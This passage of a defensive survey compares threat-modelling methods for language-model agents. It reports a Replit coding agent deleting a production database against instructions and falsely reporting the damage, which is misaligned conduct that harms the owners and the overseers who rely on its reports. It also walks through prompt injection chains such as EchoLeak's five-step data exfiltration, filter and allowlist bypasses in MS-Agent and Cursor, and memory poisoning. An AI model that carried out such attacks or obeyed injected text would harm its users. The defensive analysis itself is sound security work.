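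It's harder to see why the defences worked on every kind of attack. Both act on retrieved text, yet the success rate of direct jailbreaks, which a user types into the chatbot, fell from 70% to 10%, about as much as for indirect injection. The authors may also have changed the system prompt in other ways, but they don't describe doing so. They also don't report trying to adapt the attacks to the new defences, as a real attacker would.

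It is also unclear whether the chatbot could do what it claimed to have done. In the paper's example, a malicious email led it to reply that a customer now had administrator rights and to print what looked like a list of users and passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe this as the model executing the commands. But they mention no tool for changing accounts and no connection to a user database, and a language model can easily make up such a list. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its role, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. It could do all of these by writing text, so the 80% doesn't measure how often an attacker could have taken over an account.

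This affects the risk score, which multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The paper scores injection at 4 × 5 = 20 (critical) before the defences and 2 × 5 = 10 (medium) afterwards. An impact of 5 means a catastrophe, such as leaked personal data or a complete bypass of safety measures. If the chatbot had invented the passwords and an analyst rated the impact 2, the score before the defences would have been 4 × 2 = 8, which is already medium. The lower likelihood rating is also questionable, because the scale defines likelihood by the resources, tools and expertise an attack requires, but the main evidence for lowering the rating was a lower success rate.

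The authors acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that one sandbox test is limited evidence. The test is also stronger evidence about the defences than about STRIDE-AI, because any method that reminded the team of prompt injection could have led to the same filter and tags.

### A second list: PHANTOM-B

Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, leaves STRIDE unchanged and offers a separate mnemonic for the language model. It has eight prompts:

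- **Prompt injection:** How could someone get instructions into the model's input?
- **Hallucination:** What happens when the output conflicts with facts or common sense?
- **Anthropomorphisation:** Is the team treating the model as a person, for example by expecting it to feel bound by an instruction?
- **Non-explainability:** Will somebody have to justify an output, such as a rejected job application? The model's own account of its reasons may be plausible but wrong.
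- **Training issues:** Could the training data be poor, or could someone have poisoned it?
- **Over-reliance:** What does the model decide or control without anyone checking?
- **Missing security engineering:** Has the team done the ordinary security work for the rest of the software?
- **Biases:** Which biases does the model have, and are they acceptable, or even legal, for this use?

Many of these can go wrong without an attacker, which is consistent with Kohnfelder and Garg's broad definition of a threat.

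The list is for teams that call a language model, whether they run it themselves or pay a provider. It isn't meant to cover threats to companies that train models. These teams can't change the training data, but they can consider its quality when choosing a model. In Shostack's example diagram, PHANTOM-B applies to the front end and the software that runs the model, while STRIDE applies to the whole system. *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) explains that the list's developers removed anything that standard security engineering should already catch.

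Shostack intends the eight items to help teams find threats, not classify them. A team starts from a general threat and looks for specific instances of it, even if they are hard to classify. It therefore doesn't have to settle whether injection is tampering or elevation of privilege. It first asks how someone could inject a prompt, then applies STRIDE to whatever the attacker could do next.

PHANTOM-B omits defences because other guides cover them and they change faster than the threats do. A team that has only the list therefore knows to look for injection but not how to limit it. Shostack does hint at defences when he discusses injection, which he regards as a demonstration that controls have failed. In his example, an employee adds a sentimental story to an expense claim to get the model to approve a stay at the Ritz. If only the model checks claims, the company pays. He thinks it is a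 mistake to rely on the model to judge whether its own input is safe, and that the harm is limited only by what the model can do.

The instructions for using PHANTOM-B contain nine questions, but the mnemonic has eight letters, so someone working from the mnemonic alone could miss one. The extra question is whether the team controls which data the model can access and where that data can go. This may be the most useful question for the email attack, because the answer determines whether the files can leave.

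The evidence for PHANTOM-B is its author's experience. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack writes that his company developed and "validated" it with the largest cloud companies and major financial institutions, and that a team can apply it in under an hour. He gives no data on how many threats those teams found or missed. His company sells threat modelling training, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

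### MAESTRO

Ken Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposes a much longer list called MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, such as databases and document retrieval
3. Agent frameworks, the toolkits for building agents
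4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning tests and monitoring
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and other agents

Each layer has its own list of threats. Ken Huang regards STRIDE as a good starting point but argues that it doesn't cover poisoned training data, unpredictable autonomous behaviour or the ways that agents can affect one another, such as by colluding to manipulate a market. He writes that STRIDE would need new or adapted categories to work for agents, the approaches that ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI later took.

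Even with the extra coverage, it is unclear where injection belongs. An email that makes an agent forward files could be classified as "agent goal manipulation" or "agent tool misuse" in layer 7, or as "input validation attacks" in layer 3. The layers are more helpful for threats that a single application's diagram would leave out, such as a tampered agent registry that directs users to malicious agents.

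In a table comparing several methods, Shostack rates the effort of learning MAESTRO as "very high", because it doesn't use the four-question framework, and the effort of using it as high. He didn't evaluate its level of detail, its best use or how far its threats overlap. The learning rating is a reasonable warning for a team already trained in the four questions, which would have to learn another procedure. But it's weak evidence against MAESTRO itself, because departing from a framework that Shostack developed isn't a defect, and a team could use MAESTRO's lists to answer "What can go wrong?"

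Ken Huang does not appear to have replied publicly. Five months before the criticism, Leath and Huang (2026) wrote in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that companies have agents in production without threat models for them, and that lack of knowledge isn't the cause. This suggests that adoption is indeed a problem.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network, on the grounds that STRIDE can't trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. This seems too strong, because a data flow diagram can show the memory and the tools as separate elements with their own trust boundaries. Planning is harder to draw because it happens inside the model.

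### The designs on the four test cases

The four cases from the previous section show what each design adds and leaves out:

| Case | STRIDE with A added | STRIDE-AI (2026) | STRIDE with PHANTOM-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product summary | A for the injection, tampering for the biased summary | Alignment bypass, but no row for the biased summary | Prompt injection, over-reliance if nobody checks the summary, then tampering |
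| Forwarded files | A for the injection and the tool use, then information disclosure and elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass, but no row for the lost files | Prompt injection, over-reliance for the agent's unsupervised access, then information disclosure and elevation of privilege |
| Jailbroken chatbot | Possibly A | Alignment bypass | Prompt injection, which Shostack defines broadly enough to include jailbreaks |
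| Instruction in memory | A for context poisoning, then tampering | Alignment bypass, perhaps data poisoning | Prompt injection, then tampering, but no prompt about memory |

Of the three, only STRIDE-AI has no category for the harm in the first two cases, because it replaces the categories that would describe that harm. ASTRIDE covers the memory attack most explicitly. Only PHANTOM-B includes over-reliance, which matters even without an attacker, because an agent that can send files unsupervised can also send them by mistake.

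On paper, the best choice seems to be plain STRIDE with a short second list, plus a question about memory. People might not find more threats that way, though, and the research on plain STRIDE gives some reason for caution.

### How many threats people find with plain STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students analyse an online newspaper system. No group used a different method for comparison, so the study was not a controlled experiment. In the first two years, ten teams found an average of 21 correct threats each and reported about five incorrect ones, for an average precision of 0.81. They overlooked about 39 threats each, for an average recall of 0.36. In a third year, four teams analysed a version with more security features and had similar results, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

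The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. The researchers suspected that the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students. A team's diagram had an average of 214, counting every threat against every element. If that is why they missed threats, a longer checklist could make them miss more, which is an argument for eight prompts rather than seven layers of threats.

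Two controlled experiments compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction, in which analysts consider pairs of components that exchange data. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, ran the original experiment, and Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated it with a home monitoring system and smaller teams:

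| Experiment | Students | Variant | Correct threats per team | Correct threats per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 | Per element | 14.3 | 4.35 | 0.62 |
| | | Per interaction | 11.6 | 3.27 | 0.58 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 | Per element | 5.33 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| | | Per interaction | 5.90 | 3.57 | 0.43 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the variants in precision or speed. Results varied much more between teams than between variants. In the replication, one team reported seven correct threats and 63 incorrect ones, while another reported seven correct and one incorrect. Precision was low partly because a threat with no description or stated assumption counted as incorrect even if its category was right.

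Mbaka and Tuma also found that students identified fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds. They suggest that students don't understand how a vulnerability leads to either outcome, though STRIDE per element also gives analysts fewer chances to find elevation of privilege threats. The low count could matter for injection because elevation of privilege is the label with the most useful controls.

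We can't use these results to estimate how often people would miss prompt injection, because Scandariato and colleagues measured recall against a catalogue of threats that Microsoft published long before anyone had described the attack. Overlooking prompt injection would not have lowered a team's recall, and the threat might have been marked as incorrect if a team had listed it.

Studies in industry suggest that counting threats is also a poor measure of success. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that focuses on the largest risks first. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13, and neither reported an incorrect one. But eSTRIDE produced eight high-priority threats to STRIDE's four, and 15 of the STRIDE team's entries lacked enough information. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues studied two industrial cases in a later paper,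 also titled *Finding security threats that matter*. They found that the methods yielded the same number of threats in a given time, but that eSTRIDE again yielded twice as many high-priority ones.

### Comparisons between plain STRIDE and the extensions

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with ASTRIDE, the 2026 STRIDE-AI, PHANTOM-B or MAESTRO. Bandara and colleagues include a table comparing ASTRIDE with seven other methods, but it covers features such as support for fine-tuning and vision-language models, not how many threats each method finds. ASTRIDE has every feature in the table, and the others have none, except that some use language models.

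*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for letting agents make purchases, comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats, then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that automates STRIDE analysis with a language model, five times on the same system. They removed MAESTRO's terminology and the catalogue's contents from the input to avoid giving the tool hints. Another language model judged that the STRIDE output covered 32 of the 48 threats (66.7%) fully or partly.

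So plain STRIDE, applied by a machine, missed a third of the threats in a catalogue built with MAESTRO. This is some evidence that MAESTRO adds something, but the comparison favours MAESTRO because its catalogue was the standard. The figure also counts partial matches, and it doesn't show what human analysts would find with either method. The researchers wanted to include STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE but found no public materials for reproducing those analyses.

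*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three threat modelling techniques on four processes that use generative AI. Two techniques identified prompt injection in all four processes, and the third identified it in none. One of the successful techniques explicitly included prompt injection among its threats, while the unsuccessful one did not. None of the three identified system prompt leakage, a common goal of direct injection.

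This suggests that much of the benefit may come from having the words "prompt injection" on the list. A fair trial of any extension would therefore need three groups working on the same system: one with plain STRIDE, one with plain STRIDE and a single added line about prompt injection, and one with the full extension. If the last two groups did equally well, the extra letters, layers or new definitions would not be worth the added work. Researchers would also have to agree on how to mark the results, because there is no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model, as Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) point out in *ThreMoLIA*.

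## How the harms of an injected agent map onto STRIDE

If STRIDE labels are assigned by what an attacker achieves, an agent that follows an injected instruction can cause harm in any of the six categories, but the evidence is uneven. Researchers have demonstrated information disclosure and elevation of privilege in detail in named products. The cases of tampering, spoofing and repudiation are fewer or less direct, and most writing on denial of service describes possible attacks rather than demonstrated ones.

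Someone attacking ordinary software usually has to defeat a control, for instance by stealing a password. An injected agent already has its owner's passwords and permissions, so the controls can work as designed and still let the attack through.

### Information disclosure

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found it in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack worked:

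1. The attacker emails an employee. The wording seems to address the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. The researchers made this more likely by writing one long email that covered many common workplace topics.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and adds it to a web address that belongs to the attacker.
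4. Copilot's answer includes an image at that address. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A browser rule blocks images from unapproved sites, so the attack goes through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passes the request and the data to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, which is why Ravia calls the attack "zero-click". Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published its findings, and confirmed that no customers were affected.

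Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before this one. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, disagrees and describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or could steal only certain data, while EchoLeak had neither limit.

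Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read and showed the answer only to the employee. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares it to an unprivileged program getting a privileged one to fetch protected resources, which is the confused deputy problem again.

Descriptions of EchoLeak also show how loosely people use security labels. Reddy and Gujral call it "full privilege escalation", which is compatible with information disclosure, since the attacker used Copilot's access to obtain data. Ravia writes that it compromised "data integrity", but it violated confidentiality, because the attack copied data without changing it.

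A data flow diagram could easily have missed the leak. Copilot couldn't send email, and an arrow labelled "answer" from Copilot to the employee looks harmless. The data left when the browser automatically loaded an image. An analyst therefore has to draw the display of an answer as a possible data flow to the internet.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents in the prompt and basing access on where content came from. Gruss, of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and that the long-term fix was to fundamentally redesign how agents are built. Microsoft has since fixed at least one more flaw of this kind, a Copilot "information disclosure vulnerability" that also works by injecting commands for the AI (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-26133*, 2026).

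### Elevation of privilege

MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, includes a tool that runs operating-system commands. A filter checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns, but the CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warns that attackers can write a dangerous command in a form the filter doesn't recognise (CVE-2026-2256). An agent asked to summarise a document can then run commands hidden in it.

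Those commands run with the privileges of the MS-Agent process. Someone who could only publish a document can now change system files, steal data or move to other machines. The centre notified ModelScope, which makes MS-Agent, in January 2026, but had received neither a patch nor a statement by 2 March.

Weak filters have long allowed command injection. In ordinary software, the attacker has to reach the vulnerable input, but here the agent fetches the attacker's text and passes the command to the tool. Repairing the filter would stop the dangerous commands it is meant to catch, but the agent could still run permitted commands for the attacker.

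The centre recommends replacing the list of forbidden patterns with an allowlist of the only commands an agent may run. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, already had an allowlist. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that some commands built into the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, ran even though they were not on the list (CVE-2026-22708). These commands could change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start.

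An attacker could use injection to change those settings and then wait for a trusted command, such as one that lists a code project's branches, to run the attacker's code. The attack worked even with an empty allowlist. Help Net Security points out that a populated list could make things worse because it automatically approved the commands the attacker needed.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the flaw affected Cursor when its agent ran commands automatically with the allowlist switched on, and version 2.3 fixed it. An assessment in the same record, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists no known exploitation. The timeline in danusminimus's copy of *The Agent Security Paradox* puts the first report to Cursor in August 2025 and the fix in January 2026. The copy also quotes Cursor's guidance that the allowlist is "best-effort" and that people may find ways round it.

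The centre's advice still holds, because an allowlist that covered every route to the shell would be stronger than a list of forbidden patterns. But both kinds of list filter commands by their text, and a command's effect also depends on settings that the agent can change. In STRIDE terms, the Cursor attack is tampering with settings, which leads to elevation of privilege.

Sandboxes can fail for a similar reason. Help Net Security describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, another coding agent, that let the agent's output redefine the boundary of its sandbox (CVE-2025-59532). On a data flow diagram, the settings that confine an agent should be in a data store that the agent cannot write to.

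### Tampering

An attacker normally needs write access to tamper with a database. An agent's memory is easier to tamper with because the agent routinely saves content from whatever it reads. The altered record may look like any other note, and the harm may not appear for weeks.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes an attack of this kind on Google's Gemini. The attacker delivers text designed to be stored in Gemini's long-term memory, where it changes the facts and instructions that Gemini retrieves for later tasks. Weeks later, Gemini still gives wrong answers and acts as the attacker intended.

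OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) identifies the core issue as an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. Sotiropoulos adds that companies increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining them. This moves a risk from training into the running product. A company can inspect training data before using it, but an agent's memory fills up while the agent works.

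Sotiropoulos recommends validating content before it enters memory. This is hard to do for free text, because a false fact about a supplier has the same form as a true one. Recording the source of each note is more practical. When the agent later reads a note that came from a web page, the application can reduce the agent's privileges as if the agent were reading the page again.

### Spoofing

An injected agent that emails its owner's colleagues does so from the owner's real account, perhaps with a valid signature, so no authentication check fails. Whether this counts as spoofing depends on whether we consider the mail server, which correctly identified the account, or the colleague, who wrongly believes the owner wrote the message. Giving agents their own identities would help, because the colleague could then see that software sent the message.

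An agent can also be deceived itself. In 2025, researchers caught the first malicious Model Context Protocol server in real use, a package called postmark-mcp, named after the email service Postmark. According to Help Net Security, the package built up a reputation over 15 clean versions before someone added one line of code that sent data out.

Attackers have long used false programs, but agents make the trick easier to exploit. Sotiropoulos notes that agents load tools while running, often with little verification, and treat what the tools return as guidance. In one example from the slides, a GitHub tool returns text suggesting follow-up actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials.

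The postmark-mcp package didn't need any such text because its own code stole the data, so it is good evidence about the risk from tool servers but little evidence about prompt injection. It also shows the limits of checking identity. Verifying the publisher at installation would have found nothing wrong, and neither would checking for a changed publisher if the same one released the bad version. Pinning the version and reviewing each update would have been more likely to catch the theft.

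### Repudiation

In ordinary software, repudiation often depends on a missing record. With an injected agent, the log can be complete and still implicate the wrong person, because it shows the owner's account opening the files and sending them. The attacker then has nothing to deny, and the log is evidence against the owner, who truthfully denies having ordered the transfer.

The nearest documented case is again EchoLeak. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot left the email out of the sources in its answer. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen something like a broken image. They connect this step to standard controls on what audit records must contain.

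The source was hidden from the user, but Ravia does not report any change to Microsoft's own records, so an investigator with access to them might have found that Copilot had retrieved the email. The employer's network records would have been less useful, because the browser's request went to a Microsoft service that employees use all the time.

Sotiropoulos recommends logging the provenance of everything an agent does. For each tool call, the log would need to include the text in the prompt at the time and the source of each piece. This can't prove which piece caused the action, since a model uses the whole prompt, but it would at least show that the stranger's email was a possible cause.

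### Denial of service

An attacker usually has to send a lot of traffic to overload an ordinary web site. An agent could produce that traffic from inside the system after a single injected instruction to keep searching, or to repeat a task until an impossible condition is met.

The cost also grows faster than the number of steps, because an agent's prompt gets longer as it works. Suppose that each tool call adds 1,000 tokens and the model reads everything so far at each step. The total number of tokens read after *n* steps is then:

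1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

Ten steps use 55,000 tokens and 100 steps use 5,050,000, about 92 times as many. Model providers often charge less for rereading the same text, which makes the difference in price smaller.

OWASP calls this "unbounded consumption" in its top ten risks for language-model applications. It rose from tenth place to sixth in the August 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's definition includes disrupted service, unsustainable bills and the copying of a model through repeated queries. Only disrupted service is clearly denial of service in STRIDE's sense. An operator can run up a large bill while the service works normally, though the bill may lead them to switch it off.

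OWASP recommends quotas on requests from one source, but an injected agent's requests come from the owner's account. A quota would cap the bill, but an attacker could use it up and lock the owner out. A limit on each task would contain the damage better, because the owner's other tasks could continue.

This category has the weakest evidence of the six. Sotiropoulos gives a plausible but hypothetical example in which a security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, perhaps because of an injected alert, and other agents respond by shutting down the network.

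### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the entries and gives a named incident for six of them, including EchoLeak and the Gemini memory attack. The table below maps the list to STRIDE. The STRIDE labels are judgements, and other analysts might choose differently.

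| Harm involving the agent | STRIDE category | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| It sends private files to an outsider | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| It deletes valid records with a tool it is allowed to use | Tampering, denial of service | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) |
| It uses a credential that was meant for another agent | Elevation of privilege | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) |
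| It trusts a false tool server | Spoofing, then whatever the server causes | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
| It runs the attacker's code | Elevation of privilege | Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) |
| It saves the attacker's text and acts on it later | Tampering | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
| It accepts a forged message from another agent | Spoofing, tampering | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) |
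| It passes on a false alert that shuts systems down | Denial of service | Cascading Failures (ASI08) |
| It gives advice that leads a person to approve a fraud | No clear category | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) |
| It departs from its task and misreports what it did | No clear category, with elements of repudiation | Rogue Agents (ASI10) |
| Its log names the owner and not the attacker | Repudiation | None of its own |
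| It runs up token costs | Denial of service, in part | None of its own, but "unbounded consumption" in the list for language models |

A team that used only OWASP's agent list might not ask whether its logs could identify an attacker, and one that used only STRIDE might overlook misleading advice.

OWASP's June 2026 report *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* ties six entries on OWASP's list to prompt injection, but the number depends on how broadly one counts. Sotiropoulos's slides mention injected or planted content as a possible cause in at least eight entries, including Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents. By either count, injection spans OWASP's list as it does the STRIDE categories.

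Help Net Security writes that OWASP's previous year's edition catalogued plausible threats, while the June report catalogues disclosed flaws, vendors' advisories and reports of breaches for nearly every category. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, and Claude Code alone had 22 security advisories. Having more advisories doesn't necessarily make a product less secure, because popular projects attract more researchers and some developers publish more advisories than others. Seven of the projects release updates at least daily, so a threat model of one of them can be out of date within a week.

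We can't infer from disclosed flaws how often attackers use them. OWASP concedes in its August list that prompt injection would not make the top ten if it ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. It explains that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. This may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection. EchoLeak and the Cursor flaw don't show which explanation is right, since neither came with evidence of use against real victims.

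### Harms that fit badly

An agent can cause some harms without exceeding its permissions. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool accepts requests in ordinary language, such as to clean out old items and summarise the result. An attacker supplies text that makes the agent treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them and sends the summary, along with the affected data, through an email tool it is allowed to use, and each action is "in policy".

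STRIDE can still describe the results here as tampering and information disclosure. It fits less well when the result is something the owner could legitimately have asked for. If an injected instruction makes a shopping agent buy a more expensive printer from the attacker's shop, the agent has spent money it was allowed to spend on a product it was allowed to buy. Nobody has read or altered data without permission. The owner has lost money because the agent pursued somebody else's goal, and none of STRIDE's six properties covers whose goal an agent pursues.

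Misleading advice causes harm when a person acts on it. In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that it has checked a supplier's payment against company policy. A finance worker trusts the report and approves a fraudulent payment. STRIDE covers the poisoned memory, but the worker had the authority to approve the payment and became the confused deputy by being misled into using it. Advice can also be wrong without any attack, and OWASP counts misinformation among the leading risks by number of incidents, although it ranks seventh on the August list.

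When an injection spreads between agents, each step may fit a STRIDE category while the total harm doesn't appear under any of them. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a false agent by copying a real one's description, after which other agents send it their plans. This is spoofing, and the slides recommend signed messages and mutual authentication. These measures don't help if a genuine agent has been injected, because its signature is still valid. The receiving agent has to treat the content as untrusted even though it trusts the sender's identity.

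Compromising one shared package can affect many systems. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw stole a publishing credential for LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to language models. The bot then published two backdoored versions, and people downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the roughly three hours those versions were available. The bot got the credential through a compromised software-building setup, not through agents injecting one another. But a diagram of a single application would have shown LiteLLM as one box, without showing how many other systems used it.

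An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could undo the damage. Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat included non-malicious events, so STRIDE can cover the deletion as a loss of integrity and availability. But in practice its six categories encourage a team to imagine an adversary, and a team that couldn't think of anyone with a reason to delete the database might not have recorded the threat.

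OWASP's June report argues that the same permissions make both accidents and attacks possible. The assistant could delete the database by mistake because it had permission to, and an attacker could have used the same permission through injection. OWASP concludes that companies can no longer leave AI safety and AI security to separate teams when agents act on production data. A threat model therefore has to cover what an agent could do by mistake as well as what somebody could make it do. The same restriction on deleting data would address both risks.

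### Why checking elements one by one can miss a combination

STRIDE per element might not have found EchoLeak. The incoming email arrived as the sender wrote it, so nobody had tampered with that flow. Only people and programs with permission could read the employee's files. Copilot's answer went to the employee who had asked for it. An analyst who considered each element separately could reasonably have passed all three.

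The danger came from how the components were connected. The prompt combined a stranger's text with private files, and the answer could send data to the internet. A careful analyst could still have noticed this when considering the Copilot process, but nothing in the method tells the analyst to look for it. Considering components in pairs, as STRIDE per interaction does, doesn't solve the problem either, because data theft requires all three.

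Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, and he applied it to EchoLeak on the day the details became public. A team can use either the trifecta or Meta's Rule of Two, with its requirement for human approval, alongside STRIDE. To do so, the team notes the three properties beside each agent on the diagram and traces every path from an untrusted source to an exit point.

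The tracing matters because the properties are easy to miscount. Copilot could communicate externally through the image, though its designers might have said it couldn't because it had no tool for sending email. Memory can also cause a miscount. Suppose an agent reads web pages on Monday, with no access to private data, and saves a note. On Tuesday it reads the note, opens its owner's mailbox and sends messages. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, but the note brings Monday's untrusted text into Tuesday's session. The same can happen when one agent reads the web and passes a summary to another.

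The Rule of Two may also be burdensome. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a survey by a security company, finds that the trifecta is "nearly universal" among the business agents it profiled. If that is typical, the rule would require a person to approve the work of almost every such agent. Sound approval also depends on accurate information, as the example of the finance worker shows, so an approval screen should show the actual recipient and files rather than the agent's own description of them.

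Ariel Fogel, an AI security researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP, raises a more basic objection. He said in June 2026 that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the three properties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He considers both rules helpful for limiting damage but not complete defences.

The objection is correct if the rules are supposed to cover every harm. Willison's test, however, is a test for data theft, which needs something to steal and a way to send it. With one property missing, other harms remain possible:

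| Property removed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent can run the attacker's code or send messages in its owner's name |
| Exposure to untrusted content | A user can inject instructions directly, or the agent can make a damaging mistake |
| Communication with the outside world | The agent can delete records, poison its memory or mislead its owner |

The trifecta is a strong check for information disclosure but a weak one for the other five STRIDE categories. An MS-Agent installation on a computer with no private data would satisfy the Rule of Two, but an attacker could still use a malicious document to take over the computer and attack other computers on the same network.

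## Scoring prompt injection with DREAD

Once a team has listed its threats, it can rank them with DREAD. However, people who worked on security at Microsoft found serious faults in the method long before anyone applied it to language models. Prompt injection makes several of these faults worse, because an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt, and because the harm depends on which tools the model can use.

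### The case against DREAD

The fullest criticism of DREAD is *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Shostack mainly complains that different people rate the same flaw differently, especially in the middle of the scale. Nothing separates a damage rating of 6 from a 7 unless the raters have calibrated with each other. In *DREADful*, LeBlanc (2007), who had helped to publish the scale, asked how a 6 differs from a 7 for discoverability and admitted that he didn't know.

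Small differences in score matter because teams set cut-offs, such as fixing everything that scores above 6.5. Shostack calls such cut-offs arbitrary. One point on one factor moves the average by 0.2, so two raters who differ by a point on three factors can easily fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Discoverability can also change overnight. If a flaw that only the product's developers could have found is posted to a public mailing list, its rating jumps from 1 to 10, which adds 1.8 to the DREAD score even though the flaw hasn't changed. Shostack adds that people tend to underestimate how easily outsiders will find flaws in their product. LeBlanc advised being alarmed when discoverability is high but not reassured when it is low.

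At Microsoft, a flaw might score only 5.5 because it seemed hard to find, yet require a critical update once an outsider reported it. According to Shostack, the company's two ranking systems repeatedly disagreed, and it switched to a bug bar, a table that assigns a fixed severity to each type of flaw.

He also objects that DREAD leaves out the drawbacks of a fix. Macros in Microsoft Office could score 10 and still remain in the product because they are a key feature. An email assistant is in a similar position because attackers reach it through messages from strangers, which its owner wants it to read.

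In *DREAD and the PHB*, posted the same day as *DREADful*, LeBlanc (2007) described risk as a function of the vulnerability, the threat and the value at stake, less the risk of making the fix. He thought DREAD was a reasonable start on the vulnerability but did not cover the threat or the value at all. The threat is whether anyone is actively able to exploit the flaw. The value can differ for attacker and victim. For example, a thief who cuts open a convertible to steal the stereo may gain $50 and cause $2,500 of damage.

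### The defence of DREAD

Some users were still happy with DREAD. In a 2019 mailing-list discussion, Adrian Sanabria wrote that his company's penetration testers used it and that its scoring was "clear and consistent". Shostack (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, replied that anyone who gets consistent scores is using a derivative of DREAD that adds something, perhaps just a set of examples showing what counts as a 7 or a 3. He didn't object to this if users gave their derivative a name and a version number.

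The two men disagreed mostly about what to call the method. Both accepted that a team can score consistently, and Shostack attributed this to written anchors, which describe what each value stands for. Neither offered data on how closely raters agree with one another, with or without anchors. Anchors also leave the averaging formula unchanged and don't stop discoverability from changing overnight.

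Anchors written for one technology may not suit another. In-Portal gives reproducibility its top score of 10 when an attack needs only a web browser and no login, which describes access rather than reliability. This works tolerably for SQL injection, which usually succeeds every time once the attacker has found the right input. But a prompt injection that works on one email in a thousand also needs no login, so it could also score 10.

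### Tete's ratings

Tete combined STRIDE and DREAD in a threat model of LLM-Doctor, a doctor's assistant built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model gives one example threat for each STRIDE category. Prompt injection is the example for tampering:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | High | High | Medium |
| Tampering (prompt injection) | High | Medium | High |
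| Repudiation | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Information disclosure | High | Medium | Medium |
| Denial of service | High | High | High |
| Elevation of privilege | High | Low | Low |

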